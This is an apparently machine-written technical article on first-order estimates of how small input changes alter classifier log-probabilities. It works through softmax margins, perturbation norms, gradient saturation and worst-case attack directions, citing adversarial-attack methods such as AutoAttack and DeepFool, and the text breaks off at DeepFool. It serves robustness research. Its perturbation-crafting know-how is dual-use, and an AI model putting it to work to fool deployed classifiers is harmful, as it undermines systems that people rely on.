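# First-order estimates of how a small input change alters class log-probabilities, and the worst-case direction

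## Class probabilities, perturbations and changed predictions

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, to one class from a fixed list. Most neural-network classifiers give every class a probability and predict the class with the highest one. A spam filter has two classes, while a language model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) has tens of thousands, one for each token in its vocabulary.

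Small changes to the input shift the class probabilities, and a large enough shift changes the predicted class. First-order analysis estimates these shifts from derivatives, replacing the classifier near a particular input with a linear approximation that has the same slope at that input. The method takes little computation and gives both the most damaging direction of change and an estimate of the damage. Much of the research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a prediction, starts from this method. The approximation's reliability depends on the classifier and on the size of the change.

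### Logits, softmax and the margin

The final layer of a classifier typically computes one raw score per class. The usual word for this score is logit, and $z_k$ stands for the logit of class $k$. Logits can take any real value, including negative ones, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. The softmax function converts them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, recommended this formula because it makes a classifier's outputs positive and makes them sum to one, so they can be read as probabilities. The formula also preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit always has the highest probability. Bridle chose the name "softmax" because the function is a differentiable relative of the rule that picks the largest score.

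For example, a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, might give them logits of 2, 1 and 0 on some input. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted class, written $c$ in general, is A. B and C are its rivals, and $j$ stands for a rival.

The algebra gets simpler in logarithms (natural ones throughout). Taking the log of the softmax formula gives

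$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The first term belongs to class $k$ alone. The second is the normalising constant, and it is the same number for every class: in the example it is log 11.11, or 2.408, which makes the three log-probabilities −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Subtract a rival's log-probability from the predicted class's and the constant cancels:

$$\log \frac{p_c}{p_j} = \log p_c - \log p_j = z_c - z_j$$

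This identity is exact. A is 0.665/0.245 ≈ 2.72 times as probable as B, and 2.72 is $e^1$, where 1 is the difference between their logits. *Softmax Regression*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, connects the identity with shift invariance. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With two classes, the only difference is the log-odds, which is where the word "logit" comes from.

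The difference $m_j = z_c - z_j$ is the margin of the predicted class over rival class $j$. In the example, $m_B = 1$ and $m_C = 2$. The predicted class changes, or flips, when a change to the input makes one of these margins negative. At exactly zero, the two classes tie. The logits are therefore enough to determine whether a flip occurs, without computing the softmax.

Dive into Deep Learning defines "margin" differently, as the logit of the true class minus the highest competing logit, so a negative margin marks an error. The margin used here is measured from the predicted class, so it is never negative on the original input and does not show whether the prediction was right, even when it is large.

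### The input gradient

When engineers train a network, they hold the training data fixed and differentiate with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. In sensitivity analysis, they hold the trained weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input instead. The input gradient of a logit, $\nabla z_k$, is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to each input coordinate. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, it has 784 entries, each giving the rate at which the logit changes as one pixel gets brighter.

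Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this gradient to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class. A deep network's score is a highly non-linear function of the image, so they approximated it near that photograph with a linear function whose slope is the input gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient entry affects the score most.

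In another experiment, they searched for whole images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability. An optimiser can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. Whether a prediction flips does depend on how the classes compare, but logit gradients are still a convenient starting point because both the log-probability and the margin are functions of the logits.

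Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing the gradient. The forward pass runs the network on the input and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back to the input using the chain rule. For each intermediate quantity, it takes every later quantity that depends directly on it, multiplies the derivative already found for that later quantity by the local slope linking the two, and adds up the products.

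*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) uses the function $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at the point (2, 5) to illustrate how a backward pass computes derivatives. The input $x_1$ affects $y$ through the logarithm, which contributes a slope of 1/2, and the product, which contributes 5, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 5.5. For $x_2$, the product contributes 2 and the sine term contributes −cos 5, about −0.284, for a total of 1.716. A single backward pass computes both derivatives, and would work the same way for 784 inputs or a million.

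A backward pass avoids having to nudge each input coordinate in turn and rerun the network, which takes at least one extra run per coordinate. The computation it needs, relative to one run of the function, has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of variables, an observation that *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits to Phil Wolfe. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing the gradient of one output typically takes as much computation as two to three evaluations of the function, and always less than six. On their benchmark, a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables, nudging took about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula once, and the backward method took about twice as long. The backward method needs more memory, however, because it has to keep intermediate values from the forward pass.

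A backward pass computes the gradient of one scalar, so computing the gradients of all the logits takes one pass per class. The scalar can also be a weighted combination of outputs, such as one logit minus another, so comparing the predicted class with a single rival takes only one pass.

The three-class example now needs an input. Let it have two coordinates, and let the logits be affine, which means exactly linear in the input plus a constant. If $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ is a change added to the original input, the logits become

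$$z_A = 2 + \delta_1, \qquad z_B = 1 + \delta_1 + \delta_2, \qquad z_C = -2\delta_1 - 4\delta_2$$

| Class | Logit at the original input | Probability | Margin of A over it | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (predicted) | 2 | 0.665 | – | (1, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | (−2, −4) |

This example is unusually simple because its logits are affine. Each logit's gradient is the same at every input, and the boundaries between classes are straight lines, or flat surfaces when the input has more than two coordinates. Curved boundaries require hidden layers (layers between the input and output), and in a network with hidden layers the gradient can differ considerably between nearby inputs.

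### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is the added change $\delta$. With no limit on its size the question of flips is trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. So the analysis fixes a budget $\epsilon$ and allows only perturbations with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. The bars denote a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector, and three norms are common:

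$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

An ℓ∞ budget caps each coordinate separately, so every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time. An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the change, so an attacker can trade a large change in one pixel for small changes in many. An ℓ1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, so spreading the same total over more pixels uses just as much of the budget.

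Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.01 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 0.01, ℓ2 size 0.28 and ℓ1 size 7.84. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives a perturbation of size 0.28 in all three norms. Both perturbations fit within an ℓ2 budget of 0.28, but only the first fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and only the second fits within an ℓ1 budget of 0.28. In the two-coordinate example, a budget of 1 confines $\delta$ to a square under ℓ∞, a disc under ℓ2, and a diamond inside that disc under ℓ1.

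It is therefore nearly meaningless to state a budget $\epsilon$ without its norm, or to compare the same $\epsilon$ across norms. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) suggest converting budgets with $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $p$ is 1 or 2 for the norms above. This keeps the typical change per pixel the same across norms.

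*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets the ℓ∞ bound $\epsilon$ according to the precision of the data. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond differently if no pixel changes by more than the format's precision. In the paper's best-known demonstration, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the classifier converts it to real numbers, and the prediction still changed.

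That argument works for ℓ∞ and small budgets. For larger budgets, researchers generally want the norm to reflect how noticeable a change is to a person. None of the three norms does this perfectly, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges, though it still uses ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The norm is a modelling choice, and any result about changed predictions depends on it.

### Log-probability changes, worst-case flips and noise

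People ask three different things about a perturbed input, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

One question is how much a particular perturbation changes a particular class's log-probability. The answer is a signed number. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) estimates how much the next token's log-probability changes in a language model between two prompts with the same meaning. Here the input is a hidden state, a vector of numbers inside the model, and the perturbation is the difference between the two prompts' hidden states.

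Another question is whether any perturbation within the budget flips the prediction. For a single input the answer is yes or no, and the size of the change in log-probability does not determine it. If a class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, its log-probability drops by 0.50 and the class still wins. In a two-class problem, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is a drop of only 0.04, but it flips the prediction. In the running example, the perturbation (1, 0) raises A's probability from 0.665 to 0.727 without making A any safer against B. The gain comes entirely from C, and the logits of A and B rise equally, so A's margin over B stays at exactly 1.

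Then there is random noise, from a bad sensor, say, with nobody steering it. Here the question is how often a flip happens.

Flip risk is the quantity for both kinds of flip. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the predicted class of input $x$. Worst-case flip risk is the share of inputs that some perturbation within the budget flips:

$$\Pr_x\big[\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } \varphi(x+\delta) \ne \varphi(x)\big]$$

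Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call the same probability adversarial vulnerability, and they distinguish it from the loss of accuracy under attack, which experiments often report. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attacker can flip the predictions for 40 of the 100. If 6 of those 40 were already wrong and move to another wrong class, the flip risk is 40%, but accuracy falls by only 34 percentage points. The accuracy drop is never larger than the flip risk, and the two are equal when the classifier makes no errors before the attack.

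For noise, flip risk is the probability that a random draw of $\delta$ flips the prediction, either at one input or on average over many. If the noise always stays within the budget, this probability cannot exceed the worst-case flip risk, because the attacker could have chosen any draw that flips the prediction, but it can be far smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so on average it does not change a linear score. An attacker chooses $\delta$ to fit the classifier, so the small contributions from each coordinate add up.

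They also trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added to every pixel, then tested them on adversarial examples. The error rate was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same kind trained without noise. Training with noise therefore gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack, so evidence that a classifier withstands noise should not count for much in judging whether it can withstand an adversary.

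In the three-class example, a perturbation can change the prediction from A to either B or C. At $\delta = (0, 2)$ the logits of A, B and C are 2, 3 and −8, so B wins. At $\delta = (-2, 0)$ they are 0, −1 and 4, so C wins. Both perturbations have size 2 in all three norms, and in each case a smaller one could produce the same change. At the original input, A's logit exceeds B's by 1 and C's by 2, but C's logit responds more strongly to the input, so these margins alone don't determine which class needs the smaller perturbation to win.

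## Estimating a change in log-probability from the gradient

The dot product of an input gradient with a perturbation estimates how much the perturbation changes a classifier's output. The output can be a log-probability or a difference between two logits, but the estimate can be much more accurate for one than for the other.

### The Taylor expansion and its remainder

Let $f$ be a smooth function of the input, such as $\log p_c$. Its first-order Taylor expansion around the input $x$ is

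$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + R$$

The dot product $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ is the linear estimate of the change in $f$. The remainder $R$ is the true change minus that estimate. The equation is exact, and dropping $R$ gives the approximation.

To see what $R$ contains, follow the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The true change adds up the slopes all along the line, whereas the linear estimate uses the starting slope throughout. The difference is

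$$R = \int_0^1 \big[\nabla f(x+t\delta) - \nabla f(x)\big]\cdot\delta\; dt$$

If $f$ has continuous second derivatives, there is also a formula for $R$ in terms of curvature:

$$R = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 f(x+s\delta)\,\delta \quad\text{for some } s \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\nabla^2 f$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Halving a small perturbation halves the linear estimate but cuts the remainder to about a quarter, so the estimate improves as $\delta$ shrinks. However, the remainder depends on the curvature at some point between $x$ and $x+\delta$, and the gradient at $x$ gives no information about that curvature.

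Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The logits of these networks have kinks, where second derivatives do not exist. The integral formula still works when the line crosses a few kinks, because isolated points do not affect an integral.

### The gradients of a log-probability and a log-ratio

The log-probability of the predicted class is $z_c - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$. Differentiating the normalising term with the chain rule gives

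$$\nabla \log \sum_i e^{z_i} = \sum_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}\,\nabla z_k = \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

and therefore

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

A class's log-probability rises when its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) proves the same identity for a change made directly to the logits. For probabilities rather than their logarithms, the first-order change has an extra factor of $p_i$, as *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out:

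$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k\Big)$$

A group of classes can therefore lose probability even when none of its own logits change, simply because other logits rise.

The weighted average is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log-probability gradient is subtracted from another:

$$\nabla \log\frac{p_j}{p_c} = \nabla z_j - \nabla z_c = g_j$$

The formula no longer contains the probabilities. The linear estimate of the change in this log-ratio is $g_j\cdot\delta$, and the estimated margin of the predicted class over $j$ falls by the same amount.

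### A worked comparison

In the running example, the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients is (0.730, −0.115). Subtracting it from A's logit gradient, (1, 0), gives $\nabla\log p_A = (0.270, 0.115)$. The gradient differences are $g_B = (0, 1)$ and $g_C = (-3, -4)$.

Take the perturbation $\delta = (-0.24, -0.32)$, whose ℓ2 size is 0.4. The linear estimate for A's log-probability is

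$$0.270\times(-0.24) + 0.115\times(-0.32) \approx -0.102$$

The logits of A, B and C at the new input are 1.76, 0.44 and 1.76. A's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.441, so its log-probability changes by −0.411, about four times the estimate.

The estimated change in the log-ratio between C and A is $g_C\cdot\delta = 0.72 + 1.28 = 2$. A's margin over C was 2, so the estimate correctly predicts a tie. The single-class estimate alone would put A's probability after the change at about 0.60.

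| Class | Change in logit | Estimated change in log-probability | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.24 | −0.102 | −0.411 |
| B | −0.56 | −0.422 | −0.731 |
| C | +1.76 | +1.898 | +1.589 |

The remainder is −0.309 in every row, so it cancels when the comparison is between two classes.

The estimate is off because the slope of $\log p_A$ changes along the perturbation. It steepens from −0.102 at the start to −0.844 at the end, because C's logit gets more weight in the average as C gains probability. The average slope over the whole path is −0.411. At a tenth of the perturbation, the estimate of −0.0102 is much closer to the true change of −0.0122.

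### Why the single-class estimate errs in one direction

With affine logits, the estimate for a single class can be too high but never too low, because the normalising term $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$ is convex. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) gives the term's Hessian with respect to the logits as $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The curvature in any direction $v$ equals the variance of a random variable that takes the value $v_k$ with probability $p_k$, so it cannot be negative.

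An affine function of the input minus a convex one is concave, so $\log p_c$ is concave in the input. The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangent plane, which means

$$\log p_c(x+\delta) \le \log p_c(x) + \nabla\log p_c(x)\cdot\delta$$

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the labelled class. If $c$ is the label, the loss rises by at least the estimated amount. An attacker can therefore rely on at least that much damage, but the actual damage may be greater, so a defender cannot use the estimate as a maximum.

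Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, give an exact formula for the shortfall. If the logits change by $\Delta z$ and the probabilities go from $p$ to $\hat p$, then

$$\Delta\log p_c = \Delta z_c - \sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/\hat p_k)$, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. With affine logits, the other terms on the right equal the linear estimate, so the remainder equals minus the divergence.

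The error arises because the estimated log-probabilities are not normalised. In the example, they correspond to probabilities of about 0.601, 0.161 and 0.601, which add up to 1.362. Dividing by that total recovers the true probabilities, so each estimated log-probability is too high by log 1.362, or about 0.309.

Chen and colleagues also give a second-order estimate, which subtracts half the variance of the logit changes under the original probabilities. That variance is 0.375 in the example, so the estimate changes from −0.102 to −0.289. This is closer to the actual change of −0.411 but still underestimates the drop.

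The curvature is at most ½ in any unit direction. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* uses this to derive an upper bound of $\tfrac14\|\Delta z\|_2^2$ on the divergence, which limits how large the shortfall can get. Here the bound is 0.867, nearly three times the actual shortfall.

Hidden layers add a further source of error, because the logits themselves curve. Differentiating $\nabla\log p_c$ once more gives

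$$\nabla^2\log p_c = \Big(\nabla^2 z_c - \sum_k p_k\nabla^2 z_k\Big) - \mathrm{Cov}_p(\nabla z)$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_p(\nabla z)$ is the covariance matrix of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. This matrix can only bend $\log p_c$ downwards, but the bracketed term can bend it either way. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same separation for cross-entropy averaged over small random input changes, and notes that the contribution from the logits' curvature can have either sign. In a deep network, then, the true log-probability can end up above the linear estimate.

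The log-ratio estimate also stops being exact when the logits are nonlinear in the input, but its remainder comes only from the curvature of $z_j - z_c$, not from softmax. Its error may still exceed that of the single-class estimate on some inputs, because the single-class errors from logit curvature and softmax may partly cancel.

### Why a confident model can look insensitive

The probabilities sum to one, so the single-class gradient is also a weighted sum of gradient differences:

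$$\nabla\log p_c = -\sum_{j\ne c} p_j\,g_j$$

Each rival class's gradient difference is weighted by that class's probability. As $p_c$ approaches 1, these weights approach zero, so the whole gradient shrinks unless the gradient differences grow fast enough to compensate. The differences themselves need not shrink.

For example, multiplying all three logits in the running example by 10 leaves the predicted class the same at every input, so the same input changes flip the prediction. But A's probability at the original input becomes 0.99995, the length of $\nabla\log p_A$ drops from 0.294 to 0.00045, and the length of $g_C$ grows from 5 to 50.

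The perturbation (−0.24, −0.32) still produces a tie between A and C. The linear estimate of the change in A's log-probability is now +0.00015, while the true change is −0.693. The estimate has the wrong sign because B, which this perturbation weakens, has far more of the remaining probability than C. The estimated change in the log-ratio between C and A is 20, which exactly cancels the enlarged margin of 20.

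Croce and Hein (2020) showed the effect in a trained image classifier in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the perturbation back inside the budget whenever it exceeds it. With cross-entropy as the objective, almost every entry of the gradient was zero in finite-precision arithmetic, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant changed none of the classifier's decisions but made the same attack far more successful.

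They also compared objectives across 43 image classifiers. Under one version of the attack, average accuracy was 54.84% when the attack maximized cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximized the top rival class's logit minus the true class's. This difference of about four percentage points is much smaller than in the case where the gradient had vanished.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) identified four models with unusual logits or input gradients. For each of them, the standard cross-entropy attack and stronger attacks gave robustness figures more than 7% apart, a much larger gap than for the other 15 models. Very large logits can make the cross-entropy loss round to zero, but two of the four models had logits close to zero and a highest class probability that stayed below 0.51. Such low confidence can also make the loss change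 very little from one attack step to the next.

Gradients of logit differences avoid the saturation caused by softmax. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses them in its attack. Multiplying all the logits by any positive constant doesn't change the attack's result, because the margin and the gradient difference scale by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed.

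Text classifiers show a similar effect, even though an attacker must change whole words and cannot take an arbitrarily small step. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided a film-review classifier's logits by a small constant, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Accuracy on unmodified reviews stayed at 88.96%. Under one word-substitution attack, accuracy rose from 20.42% to 59.29% because the rescaling made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find, without removing any. Under another attack, accuracy rose only from 31.39% to 37.71%.

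Developers can cause this by accident. Raina and colleagues found that normalising gradients during training also produced extreme confidence. A classifier trained this way, with no other defence, scored 53.03% under the first attack. Recalibrating such models' confidence removed most of the apparent gains.

A small input gradient is therefore poor evidence that a prediction is stable. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) measured input gradients for different classes and found that, on natural images, the most confident class always had the smallest one. For gradients of the loss, softmax alone would produce this pattern at high confidence, because the gradient is close to zero for the predicted class and close to the full difference between the two classes' logit gradients for a rival. The pattern is therefore little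 help in estimating the distance to a decision boundary.

### Gradient norm times distance is not a bound

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a dot product to the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|\nabla\log p_c\cdot\delta| \le \|\nabla\log p_c\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The right-hand side of the inequality limits only the linear term, so the full change in log-probability, which includes the remainder, can exceed it. In the original example, the right-hand side is 0.294 × 0.4 ≈ 0.117, while the true change has magnitude 0.411. With the logits multiplied by 10, the right-hand side is 0.00018 and the true change is 0.693.

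*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* makes this substitution when it compares pairs of prompts. It drops the remainder on the grounds that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, and calls the product of gradient norm and distance an upper bound. Closeness can make the remainder small, but the approximation doesn't guarantee an upper bound without some limit on the remainder. A valid bound has to account for how large the gradient becomes elsewhere along the path between the prompts. The paper lists as a limitation that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

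### What researchers have used the expansion to estimate

Several studies use the single-class expansion to choose a perturbation or rank parts of a network, and then measure how well the choice works. Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning*, approximate the loss that a perturbation adds as $-\nabla\log p\cdot\delta$ for the true class. They build an attack from this term and measure how often it fools a network. A high success rate is evidence that the direction is useful, but not that the predicted size of the change is accurate.

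*ACE* (2025), a method for editing facts stored in language models, uses the expansion to score neurons. It treats a neuron's activation as a change $\Delta z$ in the logits and estimates the effect on the log-probability of a token $w$ as

$$(1-p_w)\,\Delta z_w - \sum_{k\ne w}p_k\,\Delta z_k$$

Saturation affects this score as well. A neuron that adds 1 to the token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged scores 0.5 when the token's probability is 0.5, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. This makes it hard to compare scores from prompts on which the model's confidence is very different.

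Saturation can still be a problem when classes are compared by their probabilities. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, linearise the difference in probability between the predicted class and its closest competing class. The gradient of this difference can also vanish when the predicted class has nearly all the probability. They tested the resulting attacks on handwritten digits and small photographs, again measuring the share of predictions that flipped. They also point out that some perturbations have no first-order effect, so only higher-order terms can describe the change.

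Working with logits does not always give an exact answer either. In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza (2026) intervene on the final hidden state of a model that takes images and text, just before the output layer. That layer is linear, so the first-order estimate of the change in each logit is exact. But they compare two sets of tokens by the log-ratio of their total probabilities, and the gradient of this log-ratio depends on how probability is divided within each set. That division shifts during the intervention, so the first-order estimate of the log-ratio has a remainder, which can have either sign. Their experiments measured object detection and counting, not the accuracy of this estimate.

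Chen and colleagues compared estimates with measured log-probability changes. They stored most of the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model, at 4-bit precision, which altered the vector entering its output layer. Both the first-order and second-order estimates reproduced the main pattern in the measurements, in which lower-ranked tokens had larger log-probability changes.

Because the output layer is linear, its exact identity applies at every position in the text. The average divergence they report between the original and compressed models is therefore also the average first-order remainder, the amount by which the estimate overstates a token's log-probability. It was 0.045 on web text, 0.090 on Wikipedia text and 0.079 on mathematics problems, all smaller than the 0.309 in the three-class example. Even so, the model's top-ranked token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions.

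## Why the worst-case direction follows the gradient difference

For a perturbation $\delta$, $g_j\cdot\delta$ estimates how much the log-ratio between rival $j$ and the predicted class changes. An attacker chooses $\delta$, so the worst case is the largest value of this estimate within the budget. This maximum has a short exact formula, and the perturbation that reaches it depends on the norm used to measure the budget.

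### The largest estimated change within a budget

At first order, a perturbation reduces the predicted class's margin over rival $j$ from $m_j$ to $m_j - g_j\cdot\delta$. The attacker's problem is therefore

$$\max_\delta\; g_j\cdot\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can change by at most $\epsilon$, so coordinate $i$ can add at most $\epsilon|g_{j,i}|$ to the dot product. Moving each coordinate by $\epsilon$, with the same sign as its gradient entry, reaches this limit in every coordinate.

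An ℓ1 constraint limits the total absolute change across coordinates. A unit change in coordinate $i$ can add at most $|g_{j,i}|$ to the dot product, so the dot product is largest when the entire change is made to the coordinate with the largest $|g_{j,i}|$. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the dot product to $\epsilon\|g_j\|_2$, and a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in the same direction as $g_j$ reaches that limit.

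Hölder's inequality covers all three cases:

$$|g\cdot\delta| \le \|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The norm applied to $g$ is the dual of the budget norm. This dual norm, $\|g\|_*$, is the largest value of $g\cdot\delta$ over all $\delta$ whose budget norm is at most 1, so the attacker's maximum is $\epsilon\|g_j\|_*$. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other.

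| Budget norm | Dual norm | Best perturbation | Dual norm of $g_C$ | Best perturbation towards C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | Parallel to $g$ | 5 | $\epsilon(-0.6, -0.8)$ |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | $\epsilon$ times the sign of each entry | 7 | $\epsilon(-1, -1)$ |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | All of $\epsilon$ on the largest entry | 4 | $\epsilon(0, -1)$ |

The last two columns use the running example, where $g_C = (-3,-4)$. For a budget norm with $p$ between 1 and ∞, the best change to coordinate $i$ has magnitude proportional to $|g_i|^{q-1}$. As $p$ grows, $q$ approaches 1 and the changes approach equal size. As $p$ approaches 1, $q$ grows without limit and nearly all of the change goes to the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$.

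A perturbation usually moves both logits, so in general the best direction is neither the one that raises the rival's logit fastest nor the one that lowers the predicted class's logit fastest. In the running example, B's logit rises fastest along (1, 1), but A's logit also rises in that direction, and it takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.41 for B's logit to match A's. Along the gradient difference $g_B = (0,1)$, a perturbation of 1.0 is enough. A's logit falls fastest along (−1, 0), but B's falls at the same rate, so B's logit never overtakes A's in that direction.

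### Limits on pixel values

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the best perturbation may have to avoid changes that the norm alone would allow. For example, a pixel that is already black cannot get any darker. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) include these limits when they solve the linearised problem of finding the smallest perturbation that reduces the estimated margin to zero.

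Suppose the two coordinates of the running example are pixel values, which can't be negative, and the original input is (0.5, 0.2). Without that limit, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings C level with A is (−0.24, −0.32), which would make the second pixel negative. Clipping that pixel at zero leaves (−0.24, −0.2), which closes only 1.52 of the margin of 2. The first pixel must be lowered further to close the rest, so the smallest perturbation that keeps both pixels valid is (−0.4, −0.2), with an ℓ2 size of 0.447 instead of 0.4.

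The way other pixels compensate depends on the norm:

- Under ℓ2, the pixels that have not reached a limit keep changes proportional to their gradient entries, and the common factor rises until the margin closes.
- Under ℓ∞, every pixel moves by the same amount unless it reaches its limit first.
- Under ℓ1, the pixel with the largest gradient entry goes all the way to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest entry starts to move.

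With only two pixels, all three methods give the same change, (−0.4, −0.2). Its ℓ∞ size is 0.4, up from 0.286 without limits, and its ℓ1 size is 0.6, up from 0.5.

Pixel limits can make it impossible for any perturbation to make B win. Here, B can overtake A only if the second pixel rises by 1.0, but that pixel can rise by only 0.8. The limits are easy to handle for an attacker with a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Each pixel has its own separate range, so clipping the sign step gives the best allowed perturbation.

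### The nearest rival

Rival $j$ can draw level at first order if the largest estimated change is at least as big as the margin:

$$m_j \le \epsilon\,\|g_j\|_*$$

The smallest budget that satisfies this linearised flip condition is $m_j/\|g_j\|_*$, and the nearest rival is the class with the smallest such ratio. When the logits are affine, the ratio is the exact distance to the boundary with that rival. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the margin as a distance to cover and the norm of the gradient difference as the speed of covering it.

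The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest logit. In the running example, that class is B, but its ℓ2 distance is 1/1 = 1.0, while C's is 2/5 = 0.4. C's margin is twice as large as B's but shrinks five times as fast. C is also nearer under ℓ∞, at 0.286, and under ℓ1, at 0.5, while B is at 1.0 in both.

The choice of norm can change which rival class is nearest. For example, suppose two rivals have equal margins and gradient differences of (3, 3) and (5, 0). Under an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norms of these differences are 6 and 5, so the rival with (3, 3) is nearer. Under an ℓ2 budget, they are about 4.24 and 5, so the rival with (5, 0) is nearer.

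Attackers often rank rivals by logit anyway, because computing $g_j$ takes a backward pass for each class, and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled for testing defences, aims its targeted attacks at the nine rivals with the highest logits.

Melamed and colleagues instead computed the ratio of margin to gradient difference for the top 100 classes and targeted the nine with the smallest ratios. In two of their ImageNet examples where AutoAttack had failed, the class that eventually overtook the correct one had ranked only 18th by logit in one case and 52nd in the other.

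Such cases were rare. On five ImageNet classifiers built to resist attack, their method lowered robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On four classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the difference was between zero and 0.07 points.

The larger benefit was speed. Their attack ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and succeeded everywhere AutoAttack did. By their count, it takes 1,900 forward and backward passes per image in the worst case, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. AutoAttack's targeted gradient attack accounts for only 1,800 of those 9,727, so the saving comes from dropping its other attacks, which the better choice of rival classes made unnecessary.

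### DeepFool

In a network with hidden layers, the margins and gradient differences change as the input moves. A single step to the estimated boundary can fall short of the real one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, deal with this by repeating the calculation:

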